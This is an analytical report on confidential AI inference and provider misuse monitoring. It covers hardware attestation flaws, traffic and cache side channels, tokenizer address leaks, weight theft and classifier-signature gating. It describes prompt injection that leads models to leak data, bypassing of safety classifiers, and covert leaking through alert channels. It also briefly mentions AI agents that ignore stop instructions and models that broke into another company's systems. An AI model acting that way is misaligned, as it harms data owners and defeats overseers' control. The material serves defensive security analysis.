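| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud firm | Machines with a TPM, a separate security component | About 300 to 550 milliseconds per check; the TPM may have flaws of its own |
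| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | New, and tested on Arm only in an emulator |

Sakurai works for Acompany, which developed TEE Anchor, so the comparison isn't neutral. But the mechanism is simple, and in tests it added only about five milliseconds to a check on Intel machines.

All four methods assume that attackers cannot reach the listed machines. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can access an organisation's own servers or tamper with them before delivery. An insider who extracts a key from a listed machine will pass every check, because the identifier is correct. Shen and Qin note that AMD's VLEK is protected by the chip's own key on its way to the processor. A thief with that chip's root secret could therefore probably intercept the VLEK.

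A list of approved servers also protects the hospital less than it protects the model owner. The owner can inspect its servers and write the list itself, but the hospital would normally get the list from the cloud firm, whose signature shows only that a server is in the firm's building. Such a list keeps out the thief with a second-hand server but doesn't protect the hospital from the cloud firm.

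Requiring signatures from two independent companies would help both of them. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust over more keys, and Apple's arrangement with Google does so by using at least two roots of trust for the most sensitive components. A thief would then have to steal two different kinds of key. If both keys belonged to the same machine, an insider with enough time might still steal them.

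### Guards and tamper detection

The list only moves the problem to the listed machines, so somebody has to guard them. Occasional inspections would not be enough. The TEE.fail researchers got the key they wanted from a single signature, so an insider could fit an interposer during a repair and remove it before the next inspection. A case that erased the machine's keys as soon as it was opened would be better. The draft SL5 standard calls for accelerators that resist tampering, but commercial servers generally lack such strict protection, and technicians have to open them to replace failed parts.

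A cheaper precaution is to treat any unexplained restart or loss of contact as a possible attack. The operator could take the machine off the list and return it only after two people have inspected it together. An insider would find it hard to install an interposer without switching the server off, because the board has to go under a memory module.

### Stronger memory encryption

To remove the weakness at its source, the processor would have to change the ciphertext every time it wrote to memory and detect data that somebody had altered or replaced with an older copy. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did both but could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped these protections on servers so that SGX could cover 1 TB.

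If the processor protected memory by keeping an eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, the counters for 1 TB of memory would take up 125 GB. It would also have to do more checks on each memory read to stop an attacker from restoring an old counter. Chuang and colleagues say that protecting so much memory without losing the older guarantees still needs research.

Intel offers partial protection on its 5th Gen Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors through an optional mode that detects altered data. Intel says this mode can help against attacks like Battering RAM. But detecting altered data doesn't stop an attacker who only reads data on the memory bus, and TEE.fail worked on a 5th Gen Xeon.

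Even perfect encryption of the data would leave the memory addresses visible. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that recorded which addresses a protected program used and worked out from them what the program was doing. This might matter for a serving engine that turns the hospital's text into tokens inside a confidential virtual machine. The engine looks up each piece of text in a vocabulary, so the addresses it reads could reveal some of the words. The record is incomplete, because the observer sees only the requests that the processor can't answer from its own cache.

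The draft SL5 standard proposes an accelerator that decrypts prompts and weights itself. This would avoid much of this risk, because the unencrypted data would never leave a sealed package. A thief would have to open the package and probe the chip, which is much harder than fitting a board under a memory module. Until such chips are on sale, a model owner that uses Intel or AMD processors has to rely on its own list of machines and on the people who guard them.

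## What can leak when every part works as designed?

Some of the hospital's data can leak even if the chips are sound, nobody has opened the server, and the loader does exactly what its source code describes. This is because encryption hides the content of messages and memory, but not their size, their timing or the memory addresses that a program reads. The service's answers also leak information about the weights.

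### The size and timing of streamed answers

Most chat services *stream* their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS encrypts each message but adds a roughly constant number of bytes. If that constant were 200, the words "The patient is allergic" might cross the network as messages of 203, 208, 203 and 209 bytes. An eavesdropper who subtracts 200 learns the length of each token. An earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues used a language model to guess whole sentences from these lengths.

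McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify the topic instead. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them, then tested the classifiers on wordings left out of training. On a scale where guessing scores about 50% and a perfect classifier scores 100%, the classifiers scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models.

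They also projected what would happen if an eavesdropper watched 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For those 17 models, the eavesdropper would find a fifth of the target conversations without a single false alarm. This projection is shakier than it looks. For four of the models, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% to exactly 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to find half of the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test questions would produce that figure:

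0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000 ÷ 2,340) ≈ 10.5%

"No false alarms" therefore seems to mean none in a couple of thousand questions, which is too few to predict how many there would be in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these figures conservatively. A government that only wanted a list of people to investigate further might not mind false alarms.

The table shows how three fixes changed the score for GPT-4o mini, a model that resisted them unusually well.

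| Fix | Score before | Score after | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Send fake messages between real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined. Microsoft says in *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, that random text has reduced the attack on its Azure service to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. A score of 92.9% can be consistent with that claim because the test contained almost as many target conversations as unrelated ones. One unprotected model with a similar score had a projected precision of only 2.3% at one target in 10,000 conversations, so nearly every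 alarm would have been false.

Newer work suggests that encrypted traffic can reveal more than a single topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted encrypted conversations into six categories, such as summarisation and code generation, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. They also identified which of ten kinds of task a group of cooperating AI agents was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. They hosted the models themselves and used only ten prompts per category, so these results don't measure how well the commercial fixes work.

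In confidential inference, the host is better placed to eavesdrop than someone watching over the internet, because it forwards every encrypted message and can time it without internet noise. The loader has to add the padding before encryption, because if the API server or the inference server added it later, the host would already have seen the original sizes. The hospital could also turn off streaming and wait for the whole summary, which hides the individual tokens but not the total length. McDonald and Bar Or cite a 2024 study in which the number of output tokens alone suggested the target language of a translation. Cohere lists timing, sizes and the model name among the remaining risks of its encrypted service.

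### Caches that several users share

A serving system can save work by keeping the KV cache from one request and reusing it for another that begins with the same text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how the software finds a match. It divides the prompt into blocks of tokens and hashes each block together with the previous hash:

- h₀ = H(block 0)
- h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ block 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ block 2)

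This calculation does not depend on who sent the prompt. If another customer has recently sent the same opening blocks, the system skips that part of the work and the first token of the answer arrives sooner.

An ordinary customer can use the delay to test guesses. Suppose the hospital's software puts every record into the same form, with the diagnosis in one block and the date of birth in the next. An attacker who knows the form could try 1,000 diagnoses, watch for a fast reply, and then try 30,000 dates of birth. That takes at most 31,000 requests, while guessing both together could take 30 million.

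*CacheSolidarity* (2026) tested a version of this attack in which a language model proposed the guesses, and reports that the attack could recover hidden information from up to 52.5% of the prompts that contained secrets. The attack's difficulty depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the hardware and how busy the system is.

A loader could accidentally make this worse. The inference server outside the trusted environment can't read the tokens, so it can't detect which prompts begin with the same ones. If the loader gave the server unkeyed hashes of the token blocks, an attacker on the host could hash guesses and compare them directly, without timing anything. Adding a secret key for each user to the hash would prevent that, and would also stop different users from sharing a cache.

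Separate caches are the simplest defence, but they lose much of the saving in computation. If 1,000 customers use an application with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, the service processes 2,000 tokens with a shared cache and two million with separate caches. Some systems share only the text that a classifier judges harmless. *Mirage* (2026) argues that these systems must still recompute a prefix marked as sensitive in full for everyone who uses it. For patient records, the extra computation is worthwhile. The hospital can still reuse its own cache within a conversation, and on a service like Cohere's, which gives each customer dedicated machines, no other customer can send guesses to the hospital's machines.

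### Words that show up in memory addresses

The attack in the previous section recorded memory addresses by tapping the wires. An attacker who controls the host can do something similar with software alone, and the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, is especially exposed.

Most current models use *byte-pair encoding*. The tokeniser splits each word into characters, looks up neighbouring pairs in a table, joins the pair with the highest priority, and repeats until no pair is in the table. For "dose", it first looks up d+o, o+s and s+e. If it looks up "do"+s in the next round, an observer of these lookups knows that d and o have joined. The table entries stay at fixed addresses while the program runs, so an observer who knows the address of each entry can replay the process and recover the text without decrypting anything.

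*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration of this called TDXRay. The attackers first sent their own prompts to an unmodified Intel TDX virtual machine to learn where the table entries were. They then tracked other users' prompts through memory at a resolution of 64 bytes and reconstructed them with over 90% similarity to the originals.

The usual defence is *oblivious RAM*, a way of arranging memory so that the addresses a program reads are unrelated to the data it wants. OTRO builds on an old version that works like this:

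1. The program shuffles the table with a secret key and adds some dummy entries.
2. When it needs an entry, it reads it from the shuffled table and keeps a copy in a small store, which it searches from end to end every time.
3. If it needs the same entry again, it takes the copy from the store and reads an unused dummy from the table, so an observer never sees a repeated address.
4. After a fixed number of lookups, it shuffles everything again.

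Shuffling takes most of the time. A simple implementation made the tokeniser 114 times slower, but only 3.6 times slower without the shuffling. Lee and colleagues noticed that the tokeniser never changes its tables, so they could keep many shuffled copies and reshuffle the used ones in the background. With Llama 3.1 8B, each copy lasts 16,000 lookups, or about 900 words. Their 29 copies cover roughly 26,000 words before the program needs the first copy again.

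OTRO also splits a long prompt into chunks, so the GPU can start on the first chunk while the processor tokenises the next. On three of the four models, prompts of 2,000 words took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as usual to produce a first token, although the wait was only about a quarter of a second. At 100,000 words, the protected system was 2% to 4% faster than the unprotected one. This comparison favours OTRO, because the unprotected system didn't work in chunks and would presumably have been faster if it had. The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, processes prompts so quickly that the shuffling couldn't keep up, and its time to first token stayed at 1.4 to 1.9 times normal for long prompts. Under full load, Llama's throughput was within 2% of normal. The tokeniser needed an extra 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, which is little for a server.

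The length of the prompt remains visible. Lee and colleagues calculated how well an observer with a list of 20,000 real prompts could identify which one a user had sent. Knowing the length in bytes left about as much uncertainty as a choice among 46 prompts. Knowing the number of table lookups would have cut this to three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to hide it. For prompts over 500 bytes, the length alone left about two candidates. A new patient record wouldn't be on anyone's list, but a published document that a user pasted in might be. Padding every prompt to one of a few sizes would reduce this leak but add some wasted work.

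A hospital that tokenises on its own devices, as GIFT-CC requires, avoids the attack. OTRO is more useful where the whole serving engine runs inside a confidential virtual machine. OTRO would also help if Anthropic moved its API server into one.

### Tools, document stores and logs

Many services also let the model search documents and call other programs, which deliberately sends data out of the trusted environment. Suppose the hospital's assistant checks a patient's prescriptions against an outside drug database. Encryption protects the query in transit, but the database's operator has to read it and so learns that somebody takes that combination of drugs. If the document store is outside the boundary, its operator could see which notes the assistant retrieved. An error log or a saved conversation could keep the record long after the loader has erased it.

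Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the data owner should be able to audit where private data go and confirm that the system doesn't save, copy or log them in a form someone could read later. For an assistant with ten tools, that means checking ten more programs, some of which belong to other companies.

An attacker can also get the model to send the data out. In *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a document or email that the model will read. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. A trusted environment doesn't prevent this, because the model inside would still follow the hidden instruction. The attestation would also still be correct, because the approved software is running.

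Attesting the tools helps only partly. Forough and colleagues describe Omega, a system that checks a tool's attestation before an agent may use it, but they point out that a tool with the right identity can still return harmful instructions. A fixed list of permitted destinations, enforced by ordinary code inside the boundary, seems to protect the hospital better. It would stop the model from sending a record to an unknown address, although an injected instruction might still get the model to include a name in a query to the permitted drug database.

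### What answers reveal about the weights

Because every answer depends on the weights, someone who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate the first, even if the weights never leave the machine. This is called *distillation*, and it doesn't require breaking into anything. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token, come to only 4 GB of text. The copier doesn't obtain the original weights, and needs a model to start from, computing power to train it, and well-chosen questions. The imitation will probably be worst on subjects that the questions missed.

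A public interface can sometimes reveal real weights too. Before a model picks its next token, its last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a toy model with three tokens and one internal number h, the last layer might multiply h by 2, 3 and 5. When h is 2, the scores are 4, 6 and 10, and when h is 3, they are 6, 9 and 15. The ratio is always 2:3:5, so anyone who sees the scores can work out the last layer's weights, apart from a scale factor.

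Real models have thousands of internal numbers, but the same algebra works with enough answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used a more elaborate version to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. That layer is a small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 4,096 internal numbers, it has about 410 million weights, or 0.4% of a model with 100 billion.

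The remedy is to return only the chosen tokens and keep the scores secret. In a loader design, the signed accelerator programs must enforce this. If one of them returned the full list of scores and left other software to choose the token, whoever controlled that software could collect the scores.

### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

The limit on outgoing data that Anthropic suggested for the loader would add to those it introduced with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. If an attacker did find a way into the loader, the limit would determine how long the theft took:

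- 1 TB ÷ 10 MB/s = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours
- 1 TB ÷ 100 kB/s = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days

A thief might finish over a weekend under the first limit but would need almost four months under the second, which gives the owner's staff that long to notice. The second limit would still allow ordinary work, since serving 500 users at 50 tokens per second each takes about 100 kB/s in total.

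These times assume one machine and a complete copy. If the service ran on 100 machines, each with its own limit of 100 kB/s, a thief who controlled all of them could take a different hundredth of the model from each and finish in 28 hours, so the owner also needs to limit the total. A thief could also round each weight from 16 bits to four before sending it. That would cut the time on one machine from 116 days to 29, and the model would probably still work well. Padding conflicts with a tight limit, because a service that triples its traffic to hide the topics of conversations needs three times the allowance.

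The limit does not prevent distillation. At 100 kB/s, the 4 GB of answers would take about 11 hours to send, and the copier can spread them over weeks and many accounts. Any limit low enough to stop this would also stop the service from answering its customers. Instead, the owner has to look for suspicious patterns in the questions, which is harder when it has promised not to read them.

### Copies that the loader never sees

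Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) also need access to the weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave them out of their report. During training, developers regularly save *checkpoints*, complete copies of the current weights, so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. A run that saved one a day for 90 days would leave 90 copies, and the last few would be nearly as valuable as the finished model. Researchers' own systems and backups may hold more copies. A thief will go for the least protected copy, so encrypting the one that serves customers achieves little if the others are left unprotected.

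For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider keeping the weights secret even from the company that trained them, either by destroying every unencrypted copy after training or by training inside a trusted environment.

The first option works with ordinary training machines, but the company has to find and destroy every copy, and a thief could steal one before it does. The second removes that risk, but it requires every accelerator in the training run, and every link between them, to be inside the protected system, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't say how to build that. Either way, the company's researchers could work on the model only through approved programs, which would be a heavy burden if they experiment on its models every day.

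### Stealing now, decrypting later

An attacker could steal encrypted weights for later use, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". They say a break-in at the key service, a mathematical advance, cheaper computing power or a working quantum computer could eventually let the thief decrypt the weights.

The cipher on the weights is probably safe from quantum computers, since cryptographers know of no practical quantum attack on a strong symmetric cipher such as AES-256. The public-key encryption that protects the data key on its way to the loader is more exposed. If it uses an older method such as RSA, an attacker on the host who recorded the encrypted data key could one day decrypt it with a quantum computer and unlock the stored weights. Replacing the data key afterwards wouldn't help. The defence is to use quantum-resistant encryption for the data key from the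 start.

An attacker on the host can record the hospital's encrypted prompts as easily as the encrypted weights, and might decrypt both years later with a quantum computer. A model stolen today may be worth little in ten years, when better ones are probably free to download, unless it contains knowledge that is still dangerous. A patient's diagnosis can remain sensitive for the rest of their life, so the hospital has a stronger reason than the owner of the weights to insist on quantum-resistant encryption now.

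## What do AI companies run today, and how do they detect misuse in data they cannot read?

As of December 2026, confidential inference is in everyday use mainly on phones. Apple, Google and Meta each run a private cloud that does some of the AI work for their phone software and is meant to keep users' text from the company's staff. Businesses have fewer options. Cohere introduced a service called Model Vault Encrypted in September 2026, and OpenAI is testing one called Private Inference. NVIDIA publishes a design for others to build.

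| System | Status | Meant to hide prompts from | Protects weights from the host? | Who can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Alpha test with a few business customers since 25 November 2026 | OpenAI | Not disclosed | OpenAI promises verifiable controls but gave no technical details when the test began |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Introduced in September 2026 | Everyone outside the confidential virtual machine and its GPU | In memory, yes, because the model runs inside the same boundary | Whoever verifies the attestation |
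| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024; Apple announced a version on Google Cloud in June 2026 | Apple, and Google where Google is the host | Matters mainly on Google Cloud, where the same isolation should cover them | Users' devices, against a public log; outside researchers |
| Google's Private AI Compute | In use since November 2025 | Google | Google is both owner and host | Google's devices, and auditors that Google hires |
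| Meta's Private Processing | In use in WhatsApp | Meta | Meta is both owner and host | WhatsApp's app, against a log that another company keeps |
| NVIDIA's reference architecture | A published design, last updated in June 2026 | The machine's administrators, but not a model owner who supplies a malicious virtual machine | Yes, this is its main purpose | The model owner's key service, before it releases the key |

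Apple, Google and Meta mostly run their models on their own machines, so they have little need to hide the weights from the host. Their systems are good evidence that a company can build a mass-market product that hides users' prompts from the company itself, but much weaker evidence about protecting a valuable model on somebody else's computer.

*OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, argues that other companies can't adopt Apple's or Google's system because both depend on proprietary hardware and a closed ecosystem. The hardware objection now applies less to Apple, which announced in the same month that its system would also run on Intel and NVIDIA chips. But that change doesn't allow other organizations, such as hospitals, to set up their own copies of the system.

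Some start-ups sell encrypted access to openly published models. *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy-wary users* (Jones, 2025) describes NEAR AI's service, in which the user's device encrypts the prompt and NVIDIA or Intel hardware decrypts it inside a secure environment. Jones expects the service to be hard to sell to mainstream companies, which can run a smaller model on their own machines instead. Users also have to trust the chip makers, and the attacks on Intel's and AMD's memory encryption make that trust harder to justify than it seemed in early 2025.

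### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI first showed Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, and chief executive Sam Altman announced a test with customers on 25 November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", which its own engineers should be unable to inspect. OpenAI says it is adding confidential computing capacity for a wider release but has given no date.

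*迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 the day after the announcement, reported that OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works, who was testing it or what it would cost. A hospital in the test could presumably use attestation to check which software was running, but it would also need to know who had read that software's source code, where the text becomes tokens, and whether any program outside the boundary reads the prompt first.

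### What has become of Anthropic's loader?

No public statement or document shows that Anthropic's loader handles customers' requests. In June 2025 Anthropic called its post "just a sketch of our research to start a conversation". Companies often keep quiet about their security, so Anthropic may not have abandoned the idea, but customers have no basis for assuming that the loader protects their prompts.

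The most relevant news since then is Anthropic's October 2026 deal with OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest. Reports differ on what Anthropic got:

- Kovacs writes that Anthropic bought the company. StartupCafe's *Un startup co-fondat de românca Raluca Ada Popa și de Ion Stoica* also describes an agreement to buy it, at an undisclosed price.
- LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) describes OPAQUE's technology and teams moving into Anthropic.
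- 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, reports that Anthropic is taking in the team while OPAQUE moves towards closing its business.

A purchase seems more likely than a transfer of staff. Dumitrescu, in *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic*, reports that OPAQUE itself announced an acquisition and quotes its co-founder Raluca Ada Popa as writing that "Anthropic is acquiring Opaque". The accounts could both be true, because a buyer can keep a company's engineers and close its products. If the products close, OPAQUE's customers would need another supplier under either kind of deal.

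The two companies had ties before the deal. Intel Capital, an OPAQUE investor, had listed Anthropic among OPAQUE's "customers and partners" in its announcement *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation to Advance Confidential AI*, without specifying which it was. By then, OPAQUE had expanded from protecting data and models to verifying what AI agents do. Anthropic may want the engineers for that work, so we can infer little about the loader from the deal.

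### Why Anthropic began keeping prompts

A provider that can't read prompts can't look through them for requests for help with a cyberattack. Many business customers had *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which the provider checks each prompt automatically and then discards it. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping every prompt and answer for 30 days. It then deletes them automatically unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

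Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts, so checking each task and immediately discarding it is not enough. For example, if someone steals a customer's login details, each of the thief's requests may look ordinary, so that the theft is detectable only as a change from the account's usual behaviour.

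An account's history makes an attacker easier to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that an automatic check flags 1% of an ordinary user's requests as unusual and 3% of an attacker's. A single flag is weak evidence, but over 1,000 requests an ordinary account collects about 10 flags and an attacker's about 30. If the provider investigates every account with at least 20 flags, it catches about 98% of attackers and investigates about 0.3% of ordinary users, assuming the flags are independent.

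An attacker could respond by spreading the 1,000 requests over 100 accounts. Each account would then collect 0.3 marks on average instead of 0.1, a difference that nobody would notice without linking the accounts.

The provider could do this counting with the marks alone and delete the text. That would be far more private, but analysts who later learned of a new kind of attack couldn't search the old text for it, and the old marks would have come from a check that wasn't designed to detect it. Nobody could later find out whether a mark was a mistake, either.

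Anthropic therefore has a strong case for keeping some history, but a weaker one for choosing 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company argues only for "a meaningful period of time". An attacker who took one step every six weeks would never have two steps in the same 30-day record.

### What customers objected to

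According to Business Standard, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the change, and that it could hurt the company's business if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI continued to offer zero retention.

Many of the objections were about contracts and law. If a bank lets Anthropic store its prompts, Anthropic becomes another company that holds the bank's customers' data. The bank may have to notify those customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy its own rules for storing and auditing sensitive material. Other rules restrict who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic would not normally be permitted to read them.

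Help Net Security concludes that customers objected only to who did the reviewing, not to review itself. This fits what Anthropic's customers told the company, but it leaves out people who didn't want any copy stored. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring and possible government access are now "adjacent concepts". Storing text also lets courts demand it. In the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats.

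### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI took up the same problem on 19 August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that some dangers become visible only over several interactions, including an AI agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. The worry about agents was topical, because OpenAI's own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. OpenAI's earlier checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing adds a check across interactions:

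1. The customer keeps its prompts and answers on infrastructure that it controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
2. Automated systems search related interactions for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can look at its own records and, if it wants to appeal, send OpenAI the relevant parts.

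For example, an attacker might ask a series of questions that each look like ordinary research. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* said the wider context could reveal an attempted cyberattack.

"Zero retention" here means that OpenAI keeps no readable copy. Someone must still store the history, because it can be searched. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether a provider's promise also covers logs, metadata and safety signals. OpenAI makes one exception. Because American law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, it keeps images that its systems flag as such, and its staff review them.

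In the version with storage at OpenAI, the scanner has to decrypt the text because a program can't find patterns in ciphertext of this kind, so the customer has to let the scanner use the key. OpenAI says its personnel have no copy of the key, but a hospital would also want to know what prevents the company from changing the scanner to send out more than a category and a severity. Attestation could provide evidence that the scanner has not been changed, but OpenAI's announcement does not say that the scanner runs in a trusted environment. The company planned to publish a technical white paper in September, and iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that the rollout began that month.

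Consumer ChatGPT accounts are outside the scheme.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in September 2026 and began releasing an early version in November. It developed EFS with more than 100 customers, among them eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Help Net Security notes that these are large buyers who chose to take part, so their approval doesn't show what the rest of the market wants.

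Customers of Fable and Mythos must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but they can now store them in their own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft and hold the encryption keys. The Stack had reported in September that customers would follow their own retention policies, so the fixed 30 days may have disappointed some. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which checks the stored data for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen login details, in what Business Standard calls "occasional 15-minute scans".

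Anthropic's description of the alerts has changed a little. In September it said flags would go directly to the customer, whose staff would handle them. In November Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for its most advanced models, said Anthropic would also get an alert but would not be able to read the related data. That makes EFS very similar to OpenAI's scheme.

Storage, encryption keys and fully automated review are optional features of EFS, and the customer must choose each one. If a hospital moved its logs to its own account but forgot to choose automated review, Anthropic employees might still look at its flagged records.

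EFS can miss an attack that finishes between two scans. Someone who stole a bank's login details in the morning might have what they wanted by the afternoon. Checks on individual requests still run between scans, but each of the thief's requests looks harmless on its own.

Storing each customer's logs separately also makes it harder to detect misuse spread across customers. When Anthropic held all the logs, it could compare them. Suppose an attacker uses stolen accounts at 20 companies and makes 50 requests through each. At the rates in the earlier example, each company's scan would find one or two marks, while 50 ordinary requests would produce a mark about half the time. That difference might be too small to raise an alert at any of the 20 companies, which would leave Anthropic with no alerts to connect. The scanners could report weaker signals for comparison, but then more information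 about innocent customers would leave their accounts.

### What the customer's keys protect

Encrypting logs with a customer's keys leaves the prompts readable during inference. In a service like Anthropic's, the API server still decrypts the hospital's record, and only the copy stored in the log is encrypted with the hospital's key. The key controls who can read the log, but an intruder on the server can still copy the record while the server is processing it.

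In Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, accurately describes EFS: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Custody is valuable to a bank, but it differs from ensuring that the provider can never read the data, which is the purpose of an attested loader. OpenAI separates the two in its products. Private Inference covers the period when the model is running, and Private Safety Processing covers the search for misuse.

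If they were combined, OpenAI couldn't read the prompts, so something else would have to write the log. A dishonest customer could leave out incriminating requests if its own software wrote the log, though that would be simple to set up. It would be safer for the trusted environment to write each entry, encrypt it for the customer, and hold back the answer until the storage confirmed that it had the entry. The customer could still delete entries afterwards, but hashing each entry together with the previous hash would expose the deletion, provided the scanner kept the latest hash.

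### Automated checks inside the trusted environment

The scanner can also run inside the trusted environment. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali of OpenAI argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safety measures as well as privacy. Tetali rejects the assumption that a provider needs broad access to user data to keep its service safe.

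In such a check, the trusted environment could decrypt the hospital's request, run a safety classifier on it, and release only the verdict. To find patterns over time, the environment could store an encrypted history with a key that the key service releases only to the approved classifier. The hospital would check the attestation before sending anything, so it would have evidence about the classifier rather than the promise that OpenAI's and Anthropic's current schemes seem to offer.

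This makes two other aims of the design harder to meet. The first is to keep the trusted program small and rarely change it. A classifier may need changes whenever attackers find a new trick, and each change produces a new measurement that somebody has to approve.

The other is openness. Outsiders can trust the environment only if they can examine what runs in it, but an attacker with a copy of the classifier could try thousands of wordings on their own computer until one passed. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the code around the classifier and keep its weights secret. The hospital could then confirm that only a verdict can leave the environment, whatever the classifier decides.

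Even a verdict can carry information. With ten categories and four levels of severity, there are 40 possible alerts, and each can convey about 5.3 bits:

log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3

A tampered-with classifier could leak a 256-bit encryption key through 49 false alerts. That is slow compared with copying the key directly, and the hospital would see the strange alerts in its own queue. Limiting the number of alerts would slow the leak further.

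The more lasting problem is that providers would find it harder to learn from failures. When a classifier misses an attack today, engineers can study the conversation and improve the classifier. If the text never leaves the trusted environment, they may not find out about the attack and would depend on customers to send them examples.

### Requests that need a classifier's signature

Anthropic's idea that the loader might require a safety classifier's signature addresses a different attacker, one who bypasses the classifier. Normally the serving software sends each request to the classifier and then to the model. An intruder who controls that software can skip the classifier and use the model with no safeguards, even without stealing the weights. This could matter a good deal for a model that is good at hacking.

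Anthropic offered the idea as a possible later safeguard, without a detailed protocol. A simple version would have three steps:

1. The classifier reads the tokens of a request. If it finds no misuse, it signs a hash of exactly those tokens.
2. The inference server sends the loader the encrypted tokens and the signature.
3. The loader decrypts the tokens, hashes them and checks the signature. If the signature is missing or belongs to other tokens, the loader refuses to run the model.

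The intruder can now choose only among requests that the classifier has approved, because a signature for a harmless request does not validate a harmful one.

The signature doesn't make the classifier more accurate, so a harmful request that the classifier misses still gets a valid signature. The simple version also checks each request without any history, so it would miss the slow attacks that led Anthropic to keep data for 30 days. It checks only the request. To check the answer as well, the loader would have to hold the text back until the classifier had approved it, which would delay every reply.

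The signature also doesn't give the hospital any privacy, because the classifier has to read the record. If the classifier runs on an ordinary server, whoever controls that server can read the record too. The classifier would need its own trusted environment, and its signing key would need the same protection as the key to the weights, since anyone who stole the signing key could approve anything.

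### Who answers the alarm?

Suppose a bank has 10,000 accounts that each make 1,000 requests a month, and five of the accounts belong to attackers. With the rates used earlier, the scan would flag all five attackers in most months, along with about 33 innocent employees. If reading one account's history took two hours, a trained person would spend about 76 hours a month reviewing the flagged accounts.

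Reviewing these alerts probably costs more than storing the data, a cost Anthropic expects to be "immaterial" for customers. A million requests a day at 10 kB each come to 300 GB over 30 days, which a cloud firm would store for a few dollars a month. A large bank could give the alerts to the team that already investigates its employees, but a small clinic may have nobody to read them.

The provider would see 38 alerts and could not tell which 33 were mistakes. Suspending every account immediately would cut off 33 people who had done nothing wrong, but waiting for the bank to investigate would leave the five attackers free to continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false alarms beyond the chance to appeal. An appeal may require the customer to hand over the text it wanted to keep private.

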